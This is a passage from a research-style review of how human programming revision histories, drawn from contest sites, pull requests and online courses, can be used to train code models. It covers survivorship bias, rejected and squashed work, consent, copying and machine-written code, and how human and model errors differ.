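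So far, models have used human revision histories mainly to learn where and how code changes. They have learned to recover from failure mostly from machine-generated attempts. These experiments can't show whether models would learn recovery as well from human failures, because merged pull requests contain so few failures.

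## Whose failed attempts are missing from the record?

Records of human work contain fewer failures than people produce. Keeping only the histories that ended in success creates a distortion called the survivorship effect.

Failed attempts go missing for four main reasons. Some people give up, which leaves no successful version to compare with their attempts. Reviewers reject some work, and model developers then leave it out of their training data. Programmers overwrite drafts or combine several commits into one. And people never write down much of the thinking behind their revisions.

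### People who give up

Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, give a rough idea of how many attempts never lead to a solution. They asked seven users of the contest site Codeforces for all their submissions, about 3,000 programs, and tried to match each failed one with the same user's accepted solution. About 600 submissions (20%) had no match because the user never solved the problem. All seven users had started competing as university students, and some continued after their first degree, so beginners probably leave even more problems unsolved.

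Ready-made datasets can be skewed much more heavily toward successes. Stoica and colleagues also looked at Codeforces-R1, a public dataset of more than 12 million submissions. About 99% of these were accepted, and the researchers couldn't link the few failures to later corrections.

Giving up also changes which errors appear in the data. Suppose 1,000 learners attempt a programming exercise. 600 make a slip, such as typing `<` instead of `<=`, and 80% of them finish. The other 400 have a deep misconception, such as believing that a total updates automatically when the numbers behind it change, and only 20% of them finish.

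| | Slip | Misconception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) | 1,000 |
| Chance of finishing | 80% | 20% | 56% |
| Finished histories | 480 (86%) | 80 (14%) | 560 |
| Weight per finished history | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | |
| Weighted total | 600 (60%) | 400 (40%) | 1,000 |

The misconception affects 40% of the learners but appears in only 14% of the finished histories. A model using those histories would train on six slips for every misconception, although the ratio among all the learners is three to two.

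The last two rows show the standard correction, which weights each history by the inverse of its chance of being finished. Each finished history with a misconception stands for five learners who had one, so it counts five times. This restores the original shares but makes the data less informative. A common formula for the effective number of examples is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / 2,750 ≈ 364

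so the 560 weighted histories give estimates about as precise as 364 unweighted ones would.

The correction also requires some record of the people who gave up, because a developer can't estimate the chance of finishing from finished histories alone. CodeNet would allow this estimate, since it keeps the attempts of people who never solved a problem.

Weighting fails for people who have no chance of finishing. Suppose 150 of the 400 learners with the misconception also don't understand loops, and none of those 150 finish. Their weight would be 1 / 0, which is undefined. If the developer doesn't know they are a separate group, the table looks the same, but all 80 finished histories come from the other 250 learners. Weighting those histories to represent all 400 learners corrects the misconception's share, but the trouble with loops is still missing.

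### What missing failures do to labels

A near-miss negative from a finished history is still valid even if other people gave up. Survivorship bias is a bigger problem for labels that predict success.

A developer could calculate a human version of Math-Shepherd's soft labels from the share of learners who finished after making a particular error. In the example, this label should be 0.8 for the slip and 0.2 for the misconception. If the data contains only finished histories, both labels are 1, and a process reward model trained on them would learn that every error is easy to recover from.

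Finished histories also contain little evidence about when to abandon an approach, and filtering can remove even that. Stoica and colleagues wanted to study bug fixes, so they dropped about 900 submissions that shared less than 60% of their lines with the accepted program. Such a large difference suggests that the user had started over.

The filter makes sense for collecting near misses, but it removes cases where someone recognised that a whole approach was wrong. In the opening contest example, it would probably drop the program that compares every pair of numbers and keep the one with the faulty formula, so a model trained on the filtered data would see how to repair a formula but not when to replace an algorithm.

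Adding unfinished histories would only partly solve this. Someone who stops submitting may have realised that an approach was hopeless, run out of time, or lost interest. Unless the person stated a reason, a developer shouldn't use the last attempt as an example of when to stop.

### Pull requests that nobody merged

For pull requests, most of the filtering happens when developers build the training set. Zhu and colleagues started with 16.4 million pull requests and discarded the 4.0 million (24.5%) that were unmerged. Bots had made 4.1 million of the original 16.4 million, including some of the unmerged ones, so it is unclear how many rejected human attempts this removed.

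Yang and colleagues also kept only merged pull requests for Kimi-Dev, excluding those that were abandoned, replaced by another or still under review. *daVinci-Dev* describes the same restriction. All three projects therefore left out rejected pull requests, although a merged one can still include a commit that failed and a later one that fixed it.

Keeping only merged work also affects some people more than others. *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (Rahman, Akter and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research on whose contributions projects accept. One study found lower acceptance rates for outside contributors whose gender others could infer. Others found that maintainers, the people who run a project, were more likely to accept work from contributors of their own region or perceived race. Programmers in countries with lower human development submitted fewer pull requests and had more of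 them rejected. Training sets of merged work probably underrepresent these groups, though this research doesn't show whether their code differs in ways that would affect a model.

Rahman and colleagues' study covers 14,234 pull requests in 19 projects that a bot had marked as inactive. General comments mostly pointed to poor communication, such as late feedback or unclear next steps. Comments on specific lines often concerned technical obstacles, including failed checks and incompatible software. Only 39.56% of the contributors submitted another pull request. That doesn't prove the experience drove the others away, because many people may intend to contribute only once.

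*On Wasted Contributions* (2021) gives the most common reasons why contributors abandon a pull request. They struggle to address reviewers' comments, get no review, can't fix failed checks or can't resolve merge problems. All of these except the lack of a review are problems the contributor tried or needed to solve. Leaving out abandoned work therefore probably removes many of the harder repairs, which makes the remaining ones look more typical than they are.

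Some work never reaches review. *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines 3,820 active forks, which are separately developed copies of a project. The original projects merged 90% of the pull requests that came from forks, but 66% of the commits made in forks never appeared in a pull request. Many of these commits were probably meant only for the fork, so they aren't failures. Still, a high merge rate shows little about how much work people leave out before asking for a review.

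### Is a rejection evidence of bad code?

The best reason to discard unmerged pull requests is that projects often reject changes for reasons unrelated to code quality. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) mainly studied AI agents' pull requests in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, but they also read the discussions of 109 rejected pull requests that weren't labelled as an agent's work.

| Main reason for rejection | Pull requests | Share |
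|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68 | 62.4% |
| The contributor or project chose another solution | 17 | 15.6% |
| The change was out of date | 6 | 5.5% |
| The design was weak | 6 | 5.5% |
| The contributor or project was inactive | 3 | 2.8% |
| The change did not fit the project's interests | 3 | 2.8% |
| The change was in the wrong branch or repository | 2 | 1.8% |
| The change introduced a bug or broke compatibility | 1 | 0.9% |
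| Other | 3 | 2.8% |

Only seven of these rejections were clearly attributed to problems with the design or correctness of the code. That is 17% of the 41 with a known reason and 6% of the total. If a developer labeled every rejected pull request as a wrong answer, many of the labels would be false, and most would have no stated reason.

An older study attributed a larger share of rejections to quality problems. *Does Technical Debt Lead to the Rejection of Pull Requests?* (2016) attributes 206 of 679 rejections (30.3%) to technical debt, meaning weaknesses that make code harder to maintain, and the share in one project was 52.7%. The two studies used different projects and categories, so they don't show a trend over time. They suggest that a developer should check why each project rejects pull requests before deciding what a rejection there means.

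This evidence is a good argument against using rejection as a label, but a weaker one for deleting the attempts. If 6% of Zhu and colleagues' 4.0 million unmerged pull requests had a clear fault in their code, that would be about 240,000 examples. This estimate is rough because the 6% comes from a small sample of popular projects and many of the 4.0 million came from bots.

Some of the other rejections could be useful too. When a project chooses another solution to the same problem, the two changes could form a preference pair, as long as the project chose on quality and not because one arrived first. Traces could include abandoned work and state how the attempt ended, without claiming the code was wrong. A developer would still have to separate these cases, and most of the 62% without an explanation would be unusable as labels.

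### Drafts that never reach the final history

Even in successful work, many failed attempts disappear before anyone collects the data. For *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories to Study Source Code Evolution?* (2012), Negara, Vakilian and colleagues used a code editor add-on to record the edits of 24 Java programmers. In one illustration, a programmer changes a value from 5 to 4.9 and then to 4.89 before committing the file, but the repository shows only the change from 5 to 4.89.

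Among the 15 participants whose edits the researchers could compare with commits, 37% of changes never reached the repository because later changes replaced them. The researchers classed 78% of these lost changes as authentic. The rest undid an earlier change or turned code into a comment and back. The undone changes may be among the most valuable for training, because they can show that someone tried an idea and rejected it.

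The editor logs also contained test runs, which commits usually lack. In 40% of the cases where a failing test later passed, the programmer had changed the tests in the meantime. The researchers counted any change to the test's package, so some of these edits may have been unrelated. Even so, a test going from failing to passing doesn't necessarily mean that the old program was wrong, because the test may have been out of date.

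More history can disappear when a project merges a pull request. "Squash-merging" combines all the pull request's commits into one, so a failed attempt and its correction become a single change. In *The Ground Is Shifting*, Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu (2026) looked at eight well-known projects that squash-merge at least some of the time. Between 35% and 65% of these projects' merged pull requests had more than one commit. Among public GitHub projects with more than 1,000 commits, the share that squash-merge rose from 18% in 2016 to 39% in 2025.

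A developer can often avoid this loss by collecting pull requests instead of the project's main history. GitHub still provides the original commits, so Bock and colleagues could count them. But this doesn't help if the programmer combined or replaced the commits before the merge.

In *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025) searched 111 million public repositories for rewritten commit histories. They compared copies that Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, had saved at different times. About 1.22 million repositories (1.1%) had lost at least one commit between copies, and 37.57% of all the alterations were in pull request branches. The true counts must be higher, because the archive has no record of commits that appeared and disappeared between two visits. When the archive did save the earlier version, a developer could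 recover the lost draft.

Unwritten thinking is harder to recover or even to measure. Editor logs could supply some of what commits leave out, such as which tests a programmer ran before an edit, but not the ideas the programmer rejected without typing anything.

### Consent and privacy

Permission also limits whose work enters the record. AtCoder, one of the two contest sites behind CodeNet, changed its rules on AI training when it revised its *Terms of Use* on June 29, 2026. The company may now give or sell users' answers, logs and related data to AI developers if the users consent.

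AtCoder notified users that it would start licensing their code in August 2026, including past submissions. Users had a month to opt out before the program began, so in practice the company treats people who do nothing as having agreed. It says it needs the program to keep its contests free.

Users can opt out entirely or withhold individual submissions. The second option could create a new survivorship effect if people withhold the attempts that embarrass them. If the programmer in the opening example withheld only the program with the faulty formula, the history would jump from the slow program to the accepted one and lose its near-miss negative. Unless the data marked the gap, a developer would wrongly treat the two remaining programs as consecutive attempts.

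CodeNet's other source has stricter rules. The University of Aizu's *Terms of Use* (2016) allow others to use submitted programs only for education and research, and prohibit commercial use of registered code. A company that wants to train a commercial model on CodeNet would therefore need to check whether it may use the AIZU histories, which include the helpful counts of passed tests.

GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) also describes an opt-out policy, under which GitHub uses some users' data to train AI models unless they object. The policy doesn't affect users of the business and enterprise versions of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. If people who opt out work differently from those who don't, the policy will also change the mix of histories. Weighting can't fully correct for this, because some groups may never agree to share their work.

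Commit records also identify people. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) links 106.8 million author names and addresses in 5.87 billion commits to 62.7 million developer identities. A model has no obvious need for this information to learn how code changes, and might repeat it. Yang and colleagues removed programmers' signatures and GitHub usernames from their sequences of commits for ethical reasons. This step does not appear in their published rules for merged patches, some of which include discussions of the issue.

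A dataset can remove names but keep each person's submissions linked, as CodeNet does with anonymous user numbers. However, the programs themselves may still contain names in comments or file paths.

Privacy can also be a good reason not to recover lost drafts. Rapaport and colleagues found that programmers repeatedly rewrote histories to remove private keys and other secrets they had published by mistake. An archive that keeps the old commits may still contain those secrets. Developers who restore deleted versions to find more failures should check them for secrets and leave out drafts whose only "correction" was removing private information.

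## How much of the record is copied or written by machines?

Even a history with no missing attempts can mislead a model if the person who submitted a version did not write it. Suppose a learner submits the first two programs from the largest-sum example, and both fail because the best sum starts at 0. The learner then gives up and pastes in a stranger's accepted program:

```
low = 0
run = 0
ans = first(a)
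for v in a:
    run = run + v
    ans = max(ans, run - low)
    low = min(low, run)
print(ans)
```

The stranger solved the problem another way, by keeping a running total and subtracting the lowest earlier total. The pasted program shares no line with the learner's last attempt, so a line-by-line comparison marks that whole attempt as wrong:

| Line | Learner's second program | Label from the comparison | Correct label |
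|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `answer = 0` | Wrong | Wrong |
| 2 | `total = 0` | Wrong | Right |
| 3 | `for x in a:` | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | `total = max(x, total + x)` | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | `answer = max(answer, total)` | Wrong | Right |
| 6 | `print(answer)` | Wrong | Right |

Five of the six labels are false. The learner only needed to change line 1 to `answer = first(a)`.

This affects other training signals less, or in different ways. A preference for the accepted program over the failed one is still correct, because it depends only on the verdicts. A model trained on the whole trace learns from a false record in which someone drops one method and writes another without a single mistake. A developer who counts how many people succeed after a particular error will wrongly include this learner.

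### Harvested answers in online courses

The most careful measurements of copying come from free online courses, where some people open a second account to collect answers. The second account, called a harvester, guesses until the site reveals the solution, and the person then enters it in the main account, which earns the certificate. Northcutt, Ho and Chuang (2015), in *Detecting and Preventing "Multiple-Account" Cheating in Massive Open Online Courses*, looked for this in 115 Harvard and MIT courses. They counted a pair of accounts only if it met five conditions:

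- **Order:** the harvester almost always saw the answer before the main account submitted it. The test was strict enough that 12 times out of 12 did not count as proof.
- **Speed:** for 90% of the questions, the gap was under five minutes.
- **Certificates:** the main account earned one and the harvester did not.
- **Connection:** the two accounts had shared an internet address, either directly or through other accounts.
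- **Public networks:** the pair did not belong to a group of ten or more accounts on one address, as in a classroom or café.

They attributed 1,237 certificates to this method, or 1.3% of the certificates in the 69 courses where they found any cases. The rate was 0.1% in computer science courses.

These figures depend heavily on the detection rule. *Copying@Scale* (Alexandron, Ruipérez-Valiente and colleagues, 2017) identified 65 of the 502 certificate earners in a single physics course (12.9%) as copiers, while the earlier rule had found only 12 (2.4%). Alexandron and colleagues extended the five-minute condition to 24 hours because some people collected up to 40 answers before entering them one after another. They also counted answers that a harvester had found by guessing.

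To avoid accusing honest people, they added other conditions. For example, the main account had to give at least six of the suspect answers within 30 seconds of opening the question, and the two accounts could never swap roles. They then read the logs of ten of the 65 main accounts and judged all ten to be real cases.

Only 22% of the copied answers followed a genuine attempt, which the researchers defined as a wrong answer or at least 30 seconds on the question. In the other cases, the main account could show a correct answer with no wrong answer before it, while the harvester's record may contain a long run of guesses. Copying therefore adds false failures to the record as well as false successes, and a model can learn little from random guesses about how people go wrong.

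In *Are MOOC Learning Analytics Results Trustworthy?*, Alexandron, Yoo and colleagues (2019) tested whether this much copying changes what researchers conclude from the data. They repeated two published analyses on the physics course, with and without the roughly 15% of certificate earners who had copied or broken the rules on collaboration. With those students included, the most able group seemed to be people who did many exercises but read and watched little. Without them, that group's average ability score fell from 0.41 to 0.14 and was no longer the highest. The second analysis changed much less.

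The team had found the problem while building a system to recommend course material. The system sometimes recommended that learners skip pages the researchers thought were useful, because the most successful accounts had skipped them.

### Copying in programming contests

No comparable rate exists for contest programs. *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?* (2026) says plagiarism datasets are scarce because the data is private and sensitive. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (Dickey, 2025) cites a course of 200 to 300 students in which staff typically found 20 to 40 blatant cases each semester. Staff often ignored less obvious cases, so the true number was probably higher.

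The most useful contest data comes from *Towards a Dataset of Programming Contest Plagiarism in Java* (Slobodkin and Sadovnikov, 2023). They collected 4,695 accepted programs for 21 Codeforces problems and compared them in pairs. In one hand-checked sample of 1,000 random pairs, at least three were plagiarised. But the share of pairs that are plagiarised is a poor guide to the share of programs that are copies. For example, 200 programs form 19,900 pairs, and 0.3% of those is about 60. If 11 people submit the same program, they produce 55 matching pairs, but only ten programs, or 5% of the total, are copies. If 55 people each copy a different person, they also produce 55 matching pairs, but more than a quarter of the programs are copies.

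Codeforces users have offered their own evidence, which nobody has confirmed. sharkss (2024), in *Mass copying in Recent Codeforces Div 3 Round*, describes a video channel that streamed solutions to six problems, after which many contestants submitted programs that were identical except for variable names. Another user, ink65536, moved up 124 places when the site removed suspected cheats from a later contest, which suggests that it removed about 4% of the higher-ranked contestants. This estimate is one person's inference from a change in rank and excludes anyone the site failed to catch.

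### Finding near-duplicates

The simplest way to look for copies is to count shared tokens. The Jaccard similarity of two programs A and B is

J(A, B) = tokens in both / tokens in either

A developer can treat a program as a set, counting each distinct token once, or as a multiset, counting every repetition. For CodeNet, Puri and colleagues ignored comments and used thresholds of 0.9 for sets and 0.8 for multisets. The table applies these thresholds to two pairs from the largest-sum example.

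| Pair | Set similarity | Multiset similarity | Near-duplicates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third and fourth programs (one wrong starting value) | 16/17 = 0.94 | 38/43 = 0.88 | Yes |
| First and second programs (variables renamed) | 13/17 = 0.76 | 25/41 = 0.61 | No |

For training on revisions, both results are the opposite of what a developer needs. The first pair is the best near-miss negative in the history, and a developer who deleted near-duplicates would lose it. The second pair shows how someone could hide a copy by renaming two variables. A developer should therefore run this check only between different people's programs, not between versions of one person's program. Plagiarism detectors such as Moss can usually detect copying despite renaming, though Dickey describes a tool that evades them by inserting useless statements.

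Duplicates also inflate test scores when copies of the same code appear in both the training and test data. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (Allamanis, 2018) measured this with the small models of the time. On JavaScript files, a model that predicted the next token got 17.7% of names right when the test set included near-copies of training files, but 8.6% when it did not. Another system's accuracy at naming variables fell from 55% to 34%. Models with more capacity gained more from the duplicates, apparently because they could memorise more of them.

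Many of those JavaScript duplicates were different versions of the same file, and a revision history is made up of such versions. If a developer splits versions randomly between training and test sets, a model can be tested on programs nearly identical to ones it was trained on. Each history should go entirely into one set, along with any programs copied from it.

As an alternative to deleting duplicates, Allamanis suggests giving each of c copies a weight of 1/c, so that 20 submissions of the same program together count as one example. This keeps the small variations between the copies, which may help a model.

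### Bots and coding agents

In code repositories, much of the machine-made work is easy to find because it comes from bot accounts. Zhu and colleagues suspected bots in a quarter of their raw pull requests and discarded any created solely by automated accounts. Filtering by account can't detect code that a person generated with an AI tool and submitted under their own name.

Coding agents now open pull requests too. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) uses a version of the AIDev dataset, retrieved on November 1, 2025, that contains 932,791 of them. A later release, with data up to the same month, contains 2.7 million, so a large amount of agent-made work was already public by the end of 2025. The difference between the two versions can't be used as a growth rate because it may partly reflect a wider search.

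Ogenrwot and Businge compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. People's changes tended to touch more files and delete more lines, while the amount of added code differed less. Agents' descriptions matched their changes slightly better. The largest difference was in the number of commits, but its direction is unclear. Ogenrwot and Businge write that people's pull requests often have more commits, but their totals average about 18 commits per pull request for agents and 5 for people. A few agent pull requests with hundreds of commits could explain this discrepancy. Because the two groups overlap, none of these differences reliably shows whether a person or an agent wrote a pull request.

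Many pull requests are written partly by people and partly by machines. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests that GitHub's Copilot agent opened after someone assigned it an issue. In 58% of them, nobody sent the agent further instructions. Of the merged pull requests in that group, 62% also had no commits by a person. By these figures, the agent wrote about a third of all merged pull requests without help after the initial request.

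In the remaining 42%, people suggested another approach, clarified what they wanted or pointed out bugs, typically in two rounds. Removing every pull request by an agent would also remove these human corrections. They record a person judging a machine's attempt, so a developer may want to keep them under a separate label.

### Is a history from 2026 still human?

A developer can't assume that a person wrote the work in a revision history without some record of how that person worked. The Codeforces rules, posted by the site's founder, Mike Mirzayanov, restrict AI during rated contests but let people use it freely for practice. A practice history may therefore be entirely machine-made without anyone having cheated. Dickey cites a 2025 study in which at least 75% of second-year computer science students used AI for help with homework.

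Some histories mix human and AI work by design, such as the 184 from the small contest that allowed AI tools. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (Amin, Watanobe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of problems solved there rose from 60% at the first attempt to 84% by the tenth. The researchers kept logs of participants' prompts because the programs alone don't show whether a person or a model found each repair.

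The simplest protection is a cut-off date. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and Dickey reports that plagiarism in one introductory course then rose significantly as students turned from online solutions to AI-generated code. CodeNet dates from 2021, so all of it predates ChatGPT, while the Pencil Code traces run until 2024 and the later ones would need to be removed. Data from before the cut-off could still include machine-written code, because researchers had already shown that students could use an earlier model, GPT-J, to write code that Moss did not flag. An early cut-off also does nothing about ordinary copying, and it leaves out newer languages and libraries.

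Provenance marks, which record where a version came from, would let developers use newer work. Copilot's cloud agent leaves a public log of each session, linked from the pull request, so a developer can see which changes it made. Most other agents leave no public logs, and neither does Copilot when someone uses it inside a code editor, so a missing mark doesn't show that a person worked alone. Sites could store a label with each version, such as "typed", "pasted", "generated" or "unknown", since one history often contains several kinds.

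### Filters and the honest work they remove

Without such marks, a developer has to infer authorship from behaviour. Each of the usual filters also catches honest work.

| Filter | What it is meant to catch | Honest work it would also remove |
|---|---|---|
| Very short time between attempts | A pasted answer | A one-character repair, or a rewrite prepared elsewhere |
| Sudden large edit | Someone else's program | A real fresh start, or reuse of one's own code |
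| Match with earlier accepted work | A copied solution | A short problem that most people solve the same way |
| Linked accounts | Harvesting | Relatives, classmates or people on a shared network |

Time and size are more useful together, because a large change within seconds is harder to explain than a large change or a short gap alone. In *Catch some cheaters in Codeforces Round 1098 (Div. 2)* (2026), a user treats completely different programs submitted about a minute apart as a sign of AI use. Even this can be innocent, since many contestants prepare code for common algorithms and paste it into every solution. *PasteTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for detecting pasted code in programming courses, reports that one student lost the typing history by pasting in code from another project on the same computer.

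The size of an edit is also a poor indicator of its value. Amin and colleagues found no relation between how much a program changed and how much AI judges thought it had improved (correlation 0.0007).

Matching submissions against earlier work can miss code from an AI model, which may match nothing, and can also flag honest work. Dickey reports that on some exercises with solutions of about ten lines, Moss flagged 93% of submissions as similar, with no evidence of cheating. When Slobodkin and Sadovnikov tested six detectors on difficult pairs of contest submissions, the best overall found 83% of the plagiarised pairs, but a third of the pairs it flagged were honest. Removing the contestants' prepared code cut that share to a quarter. One of the researchers, who had five years of contest experience, also had trouble judging pairs, and left out 789 of 1,700 as too ambiguous to label.

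Links between accounts are the strongest evidence of harvesting, but Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that a parent and child taking the same course could produce the same pattern. They excluded busy networks, which protects some honest users, but Alexandron and colleagues dropped this exclusion because it hid real cases. Few outside developers can use this filter because it needs internet addresses, which datasets such as CodeNet lack.

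Filtering out copied histories can create a new survivorship effect, because the honest histories removed by mistake are not a random sample. Suppose 100 of 1,000 histories contain a copied answer, and 150 of the 900 honest ones contain a real fresh start. A filter on large edits removes 80 of the copied histories, but also 90 honest ones, 80 of which contain fresh starts. Copied histories fall from 10% of the data to 2.4%, but the share of honest histories with fresh starts also falls, from 17% to 9%.

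How strictly a developer should filter out copied or machine-written code depends on the training signal. For labels on lines, a developer can drop every pair of versions separated by a near-total rewrite, because the labels would be misleading even if the learner wrote the new version. For preference pairs, the verdict is enough, no matter who wrote the accepted program. Traces need the most care because they are useful for showing how one person got from one version to the next. If a learner submits two failed programs and then a suspiciously different one, a developer could cut the history just before the third program and keep the first two.

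## Do human mistakes resemble the mistakes models make?

Even a complete revision history that is entirely a person's own work can contain mistakes that the model being trained would never make. Teaching the model to avoid them might achieve very little.

Suppose a model solves a certain contest problem half the time. It makes one typical error with probability 0.3, and it would make the error in a human history with probability 0.001. Its other errors account for the remaining 0.199. If training removes one error completely and the model's other answers all become more likely in proportion, the chance of a correct program changes as follows:

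| Error removed | Chance of a correct program |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| The human error | 0.5 / 0.999 = 0.5005 |
| The model's typical error | 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.714 |

DPO's loss would not show this difference because it depends on probability ratios. If training makes the human error ten times less likely and leaves the correct program's probability unchanged, the loss for that pair falls from 0.69 to 0.27 (with β = 0.5). The model would seem to have learned a lot from the pair, yet it would write almost exactly the same programs as before.

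Real errors are more closely related than this. A model that learns not to start a running maximum at 0 may also choose other starting values correctly more often, so training on corrections of a rare error can still reduce common ones.

The calculation also applies only to a model that writes answers. A checker, such as a process reward model, may have to score programs by students, colleagues or other models, and these can contain errors that its own base model would hardly ever produce. Human errors could therefore help a checker even when they don't help a generator. But this depends on whose work it will check, and a mismatch between the errors in its training data and those in the work it checked may have been one reason PRM800K did worse in Wang and colleagues' tests.

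Some indirect evidence suggests that unfamiliar code is harder to check. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 whether programs were correct. Its accuracy on human programs fell steadily as the problems got harder, while its accuracy on its own programs rose again on the hardest ones. They suggest that human programs follow a logic that may differ from the model's training data. But the rise may have a simpler explanation. Most of the model's own programs for the hardest problems are probably wrong, so it could score well by calling most of them incorrect, without finding any mistakes.

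### Which errors are more varied?

Zhang and colleagues also compared the errors themselves, using 200 problems from AtCoder. They ran each failed program on all of its problem's tests and recorded 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. They then compared programs by the cosine similarity of their results, which here equals the share of tests on which two programs agree minus the share on which they disagree. A score of 0.8 means that two programs had the same result on 90% of the tests.

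Most pairs of model-written failures had similarity scores above 0.8, and failures by the same model were even more alike. Human failures were much more varied. Combining several models widened the range of errors, but generating more programs with one model had little effect.

Part of the difference may come from how the programs were compared. The human programs presumably came from many people, so a group of models is a fairer match for them than a single model. The measure also gives any two programs that fail every test a similarity of 1, even if their bugs are different. This could matter a lot, because in *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), a study of open code models, most wrong answers passed no tests, although the paper presents this as a limitation of its stored results.

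People and models differ in the kinds of errors they make. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) compares human contestants' rejected programs with those of OpenAI's o3-mini on 125 problems. The model made 34 more errors in the logic of its algorithms than people did, but 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. Only people made errors in starting values or in the format of input and output.

The largest-sum example contains such an error, because its best sum starts at 0. A history like that may be excellent material for a tutor or a checker but almost no use to a model that already gets starting values right. The human advantage in algorithms is also notable because o3-mini could not run its programs before submitting them. This should mainly have caused simple coding slips, yet the model made fewer of them than humans did.

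Newer models seem to have moved further in the same direction. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro seldom wrote code that failed to compile, and that their remaining failures were mostly wrong answers and programs that ran too slowly. That analysis covers only the models' errors, so it doesn't show whether people failed the same problems in the same way.

### Can a model imitate a student's mistakes?

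If a model could produce realistic human errors on request, developers would have less need for real revision histories. Two studies from 2024 tested whether the models of the time could do this.

MacNeil, Rogalska and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Students*, had GPT-4 put bugs into five correct Java programs. They compared the 375 results with a list of 18 common mistakes from an earlier study of 37 million student compilations. When they simply asked for bugs, 68.8% of GPT-4's results fell outside the list. Mismatched brackets, the students' most common mistake, made up 33.1% of their errors but only 4.8% of GPT-4's.

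Much of the mismatch disappeared when the researchers described the common mistakes in the prompt. The share outside the list fell to 6.4%, or 9.6% when the prompt also gave each mistake's frequency. Only the prompt with frequencies produced a mix of syntax, type and other errors that did not differ significantly from the students'. Even then, GPT-4 overused some mistakes. A stray semicolon after an if-statement or loop header accounted for 8.0% of its results but 2.1% of student errors.

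The figure of 68.8% makes GPT-4's bugs look less realistic than they were, because it includes off-by-one errors, such as starting a loop at 1 instead of 0. These errors made up 18.4% of the plain-prompt results. The list of 18 mistakes didn't include them, although students make them too, and the second half of the same paper uses data on off-by-one errors from 900 students.

In *LLM-itation is the Sincerest Form of Data*, Leinonen, MacNeil and colleagues (2024) used a different measure, the tests that wrong programs pass. They had GPT-4o write 1,500 incorrect programs for 20 exercises from courses in New Zealand and Finland. For five of the exercises, the table shows the average share of wrong programs that passed a given test.

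| Exercise | Real students | Plain prompt | Prompt with the tests | Prompt with tests and failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a password | 17.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Find the best run of trading days | 54.9% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 19.8% |
| Strike out a word in a phrase | 57.5% | 10.2% | 9.5% | 10.0% |
| Find the largest prime below a limit | 81.1% | 80.5% | 68.8% | 83.7% |
| Add one to a very long number | 40.0% | 50.0% | 77.6% | 73.0% |

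On the password exercise, every program with an artificial error failed every test, while the students' programs were sometimes partly right. The same pattern was weaker on the trading and strike-out exercises. For these exercises, real histories would be a much better source of near-miss negatives. On the last exercise, however, the artificial errors were milder than the real ones.

Leinonen and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion overall. In the Finnish data, none of the prompts gave pass rates that differed significantly from the students'. The same was true of the prompt with failure rates in the New Zealand data. But the statistical test pooled all the exercises in each course, so errors that were too severe on one exercise could offset errors that were too mild on another. In the New Zealand data, the average gap for an exercise was still 21.1 percentage points with the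 failure-rate prompt, slightly more than the 19.3 points with the plain prompt.

Both studies measured deliberate imitation, so they don't show what mistakes GPT-4 or GPT-4o made when asked for correct answers. Later work suggests that fine-tuned models imitate students better than prompted ones. A small model that Niousha and colleagues trained on real submissions came much closer to students' test results than a prompted GPT-5 did.

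### Do models repair work the way people do?

A revision history also records how someone responded to a mistake. Stoica and colleagues collected their Codeforces histories to compare the repairs in them with repairs by three models from the GPT-5 family. Filtering left 567 pairs, each made up of a failed program and the same user's accepted version. They tested the models on 356 of these pairs and told each model to change as few lines as possible.

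The similarity score is the number of unchanged lines divided by the total number of unchanged, deleted and added lines. Between the third and fourth largest-sum programs, five lines are unchanged, one is deleted and one is added, so the similarity is 5/7 = 0.71. If a model repaired the third program by replacing three of its six lines, the similarity would be 3/9 = 0.33. The ratio of the model's score to the person's is 0.47, which is below 1 because the model changed more than the person did.

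| Similarity of the person's repair | Pairs | Ratio, GPT-5-nano | Ratio, GPT-5.1 | Solved by repairing, GPT-5.1 | Solved from scratch, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 60 | 0.59 | 1.02 | 83% | 97% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 66 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 91% | 97% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 115 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 86% | 98% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 115 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 95% | 93% |

GPT-5-nano always rewrote much more of the program than the person had. GPT-5.1 changed about as much as the person when the human repair was large, but more when it was small. Over all 356 pairs, GPT-5.1 solved about 89% of the problems when it repaired the person's failed but nearly correct program, and 96% when it started from scratch.

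The demand for small edits may have caused some of that loss. A longer prompt with stricter rules brought GPT-5.1's repairs closer to the originals but lowered the share solved to about 84%. The problems were also old enough that the models may have seen solutions in training, which would help them most when they write a program from scratch. The claim that models rewrite more than people holds only for local repairs, because the comparison excluded cases in which a person rewrote most of the program.

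Pairs like these could still be useful for teaching a model to fix a user's program without replacing it. The strongest model tested was good at solving the problems but less good at leaving correct lines alone.

### Do people recover from failure differently?

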